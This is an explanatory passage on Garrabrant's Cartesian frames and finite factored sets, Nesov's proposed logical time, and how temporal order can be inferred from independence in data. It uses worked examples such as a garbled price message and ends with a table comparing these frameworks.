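An agent can *observe* a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that acts like the first when the fact holds and like the second when it doesn't. Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in this sense. He would need, for example, a plan that starts with 0 if Zoe writes 0 and with 1 if she writes 1. No row does this, because in the last column Zoe always writes the opposite of his first digit.

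But Yosef can use Zoe's digit when he chooses the third one. To express this, Garrabrant represents a time as a *partition* of the worlds, which is a division into non-overlapping groups. Worlds are in the same group if their histories agree up to that time. At the start, all eight numbers are in one group. After the first digit there are two groups, after the second there are four, and after the third each number has its own group. Each partition is *finer* than the one before, because it only splits existing groups.

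To describe Yosef's position after he chooses the first digit, the modeller moves that choice into the environment. The environment now has four options, one for each possible combination of the first two digits. Yosef has 16 plans, because he can answer each combination with 0 or 1. Although he has more plans than before, he has less control, because he can no longer make sure that the number starts with 1. But he can now observe Zoe's digit.

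Garrabrant proves that, in general, as the partitions become finer, an agent never gains control over anything new and never loses the ability to observe anything. He compares the passage of time to a ritual in which an agent sacrifices control to act on more information.

The theorem doesn't determine which order is the real one, because it holds for any sequence of finer and finer partitions. If the modeller moves the third digit into the environment first, Yosef also loses control, but he still can't observe Zoe's digit, because his remaining choice is the first digit, which he writes before she writes anything. The modeller can therefore infer the order from which facts become observable when the agent gives up a particular choice.

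Garrabrant suggested a definition that would list every choice an agent could make while observing a given fact, but he did not develop it. A year later, he wrote that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time.

The frameworks have other gaps. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave probability to future work, so the theory can't yet express maximizing expected utility. *Time in Cartesian Frames* calls logical uncertainty a major open problem. A frame lists complete possible worlds, which suits uncertainty about whether it will rain but works less well for uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation, because only one answer is logically possible.

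### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) derives temporal order from independence. It starts with a finite set of possibilities. A *factorization* of this set is a set of partitions, called *factors*, such that choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one possibility.

Suppose head office sends a store a 1 for the high price or a 0 for the low price, and the line sometimes garbles the message by changing the digit. There are four possibilities, written as the digit sent followed by the digit received: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three questions each divide them in half:

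- X: which digit did head office send?
- Y: which digit did the store receive?
- V: did the line garble the message?

V is the exclusive or (XOR) of the other two, so it is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of these questions form a factorization, because their answers together identify one possibility. The only other factorization has a single factor that separates all four possibilities. A set of 12 possibilities has 13,638,241 factorizations, while a set of seven has only one because seven is prime.

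The *history* h(X) of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have nothing in common, and X is *before* Y if the history of Y contains the history of X:

$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

The factors are independent sources of chance, much like the noise terms in structural equations. If the factors are the digit sent, X, and the garbling, V, then h(X) = {X} and h(V) = {V}, while the digit received, Y, has h(Y) = {X, V}. X and V are therefore orthogonal, and both are strictly before Y. This order is partial and doesn't involve a clock.

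But if Y and V were the factors, the digit received would come before the digit sent. The order therefore depends on the factorization, and the theory needs a way to choose one.

### Finding the order in data

Garrabrant's answer is to use probabilities. Suppose head office sends a 1 on 60 percent of days, and the line garbles 10 percent of messages whichever digit it carries. Garbling is then independent of the digit sent but not of the digit received, because the line has garbled about 14 percent of the 0s that arrive and only 7 percent of the 1s. An observer who sees that X and V are independent, and assumes that they are therefore orthogonal, can work out the order:

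1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so h(X) has nothing in common with h(V). All of h(X) must therefore be in h(Y).
3. The same argument with X and V swapped shows that all of h(V) is in h(Y).
4. V varies, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

This conclusion holds for every factored set that fits the data, even one with hidden factors.

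In a causal graph with only X and Y, the two variables are dependent and the arrow could point either way. If someone adds V as a third variable, standard methods find the right graph, with arrows from X and V into Y. Garrabrant's method doesn't require anyone to think of V, because it considers every partition of the possibilities. Four possibilities have 15 partitions, many of which are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly.

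The step from independence to orthogonality relies on Garrabrant's *fundamental theorem*. Two variables are orthogonal given a third variable Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. Conditioning on Z requires a slightly different definition of history, because learning Z can connect factors, just as learning the state of the lamp over the door connected its two switches. Two variables are orthogonal given Z if their histories share no factors for each value of Z.

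In the proof, Garrabrant writes the probability of every event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If independence holds whatever those probabilities are, the polynomials on the two sides of the equation that defines independence must be identical. Breaking them into irreducible parts then shows that the variables depend on different factors.

But independence in a single distribution can be a coincidence. If head office sends a 1 on exactly half of all days, then 10 percent of received 0s and 10 percent of received 1s are garbled. Garbling now looks orthogonal to the digit received as well as to the digit sent, and the argument above would put each digit strictly before the other. No factored set fits this pattern. Garrabrant told Filan that Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs has the same problem. Both theories assume that probabilities don't line up by chance,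 but people with no information often assign a probability of exactly one half.

If the line also garbles half of all messages, any two of X, Y and V are independent, although any two determine the third. Garrabrant expects this pattern to come up often when a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. He doesn't know how to infer an order from it, so logical uncertainty remains a problem for this theory too.

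### From graphs to factored spaces

*Factored space models* shows how to convert a causal graph into a factored space model by giving each node one factor for every combination of values its parents can have. Suppose a price of 20 or 25 dollars influences which of two ads an editor writes. The price has one factor, and the ad has two, one for what the editor would write at 20 dollars and one for what they would write at 25.

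A node's history contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors. For nodes of the original graph, "before" therefore means "ancestor of". *Structural independence*, the paper's name for orthogonality, means the same as d-separation. The conversion loses nothing, but it can make the model much larger. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 factors.

A factored space can't always be converted into a graph. In the example of the sales figures, suppose the factors are the number of small jackets, the number of large jackets and the error in the estimate, and assume for simplicity that the two sizes sell independently. If the total is known, the detailed figures depend only on the two jacket factors and the estimate only on the error, so they are independent. If the detailed figures are known, the total can't vary, so its history is empty and it is independent of the estimate.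 If nothing is known, all three variables depend on the jacket factors. The factored space represents all of these facts at once, which no graph can do.

The theory also gives the order that *Saving Time* called for. A coarse version of a variable can never have factors that the detailed version lacks, so it never comes later than the detailed version. It comes strictly earlier only if it leaves out a factor. In this example, the total and the detailed figures have the same history, so neither comes first, but the number of small jackets comes strictly before the detailed figures.

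This removes the loop in Garrabrant's account of decisions if the agent's prediction really is a coarse version of what happens. The prediction can then come before the choice, and the choice before the detailed consequences. But this argument doesn't establish where a fallible prediction belongs in the order, so Filan's objection still limits how many real decisions the account covers.

Two variables can also share a history without sharing information. Suppose someone encrypts a message by flipping each bit where a random key of the same length has a 1. If every bit of the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message, so the two are independent. They are not structurally independent, because the message helped to produce the text and so they share a history.

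The sets in both papers are finite, and Garrabrant gives examples of what goes wrong with infinite sets. In an infinite series of independent coin tosses, "Were they all heads?" and "Were they all tails?" both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't be orthogonal. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of these outcomes has probability zero, so the two questions are independent and the fundamental theorem fails.

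Some questions about an infinite series of coin tosses have no history, because no smallest set of factors determines the answer. For example, whether heads came up only finitely often doesn't depend on the first million tosses, or on any other finite number of them. Garrabrant conjectures that the theorem still holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values. He would like an infinite version partly because "before" doesn't require a next step, so it might describe continuous time.

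### Observation and "what if" questions

An agent in a factored set is a partition whose groups are its options. Garrabrant says that the agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about.

The second condition is close to the assumption Wentworth needed for his result about distributed decisions. The condition fails in the case of the predictor who tosses a coin, because the agent's choice on tails affects its reward on heads, so by this definition the agent doesn't observe the coin.

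Factored sets also handle "what if" questions differently from graphs. To answer one, the modeller changes the values of some factors and keeps the rest. In the garbled-message example, with X and V as the factors, it is clear what would have happened if head office had sent a 0. It is less clear what would have happened if the store had received a 0, because either the message or the garbling could have been different. In a computation graph, an intervention sets Y to 0 and leaves X and V unchanged.

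The ambiguity doesn't matter if the question is only about what follows from the digit received. A cashier who sets the price according to that digit will charge the low price either way. Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't.

The order of events can also depend on circumstances, as in Witsenhausen's model of decisions without a fixed sequence. Garrabrant defines *conditional time* by comparing histories given some event. In the example of the supplier who phones whichever line is free, the store decides before head office if the store answers, and after head office if head office answers. A single factored set can represent both cases. Garrabrant isn't sure whether conditional time matters philosophically.

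### Ordering partial observations

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vladimir Nesov proposed another source of order, which he calls *logical time*. Nesov treats an observation as later than another if it includes everything in the other and more. For example, if a program prints a list of prices, seeing "20, 25" is later than seeing only "20". The order is partial because neither of two observations may include the other, as when one person knows only a store's takings and another knows only the text of an ad. The cuts of a computation graph have the same kind of order, with a larger cut coming later than any cut it contains.

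Formally, the order comes from a collection of propositions:

$$x \le y \iff \text{every proposition true at } x \text{ is also true at } y.$$

Propositions must therefore stay true once they become true. "The program has printed a 25" qualifies, but "the program has printed exactly two prices" doesn't, because a third price would make it false. "The program will never print a 30" doesn't qualify either if the program can run forever, because no finite observation could establish it.

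Nesov proposed this restriction because an agent's own decisions move it forward in logical time. If it reasons only with propositions that stay true, its decisions never invalidate what it already knows. He hoped this might help with arguments like the one that leads a program to take 5 dollars instead of 10, because the agent would reason from the moment of decision without using facts from its logical future.

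Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he couldn't follow part of the proposal and asked how it compares with Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Nesov clarified his definitions but didn't make the comparison, and said he had only a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study. The mathematics he refers to, *domain theory*, is an established way to describe what programs compute, but its use for decisions is still only a suggestion.

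### Comparing the sources of order

| | Computation graph | Cartesian frames | Factored sets | Ordered observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Local computations and arrows | Options and the worlds they produce | Possibilities and independent factors | Partial observations and lasting propositions |
| Order | Partial, from the arrows | A sequence of finer partitions that the modeller chooses | Partial, from which histories contain others | Partial, from which observations extend others |
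| Subagents | Regions of the graph | Team members, or agents with fewer options | Groups of factors | Not defined |
| Levels of description | Usually separate graphs | A function from detailed worlds to coarse ones | Coarse and detailed variables in one set | Less complete observations, or weaker propositions |

Every entry in the second row depends on something the modeller supplies in the first row. Factored sets come closest to deriving time, because data can count for or against a factorization. But any probability distribution also fits a model with a single factor, in which all non-constant variables have the same history and none comes strictly before another. To find an order, the observer has to treat independence as a sign of separate causes.

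The frameworks are also useful for different questions about agents made of parts. A Cartesian frame describes what a team can guarantee but not how its members communicate. A computation graph shows which members receive information from which others, but a modeller still has to work out what they could achieve together. Factored sets partly connect the two approaches. A set with two factors is a Cartesian frame without labels for agent and environment, and a third factor can divide the agent into two members. Nesov's proposal can't be compared in this way because it has no account of an agent's options.

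Inferring an order from data is also much harder than the example of the garbled message suggests. Garrabrant doesn't know whether any algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a list of independence facts. He also told Filan that the method makes most sense for situations that can be repeated a very large number of times. Head office could send the store thousands of test messages to learn how the line behaves, but it couldn't repeat the same business day that often to learn which of its employees' decisions came first.
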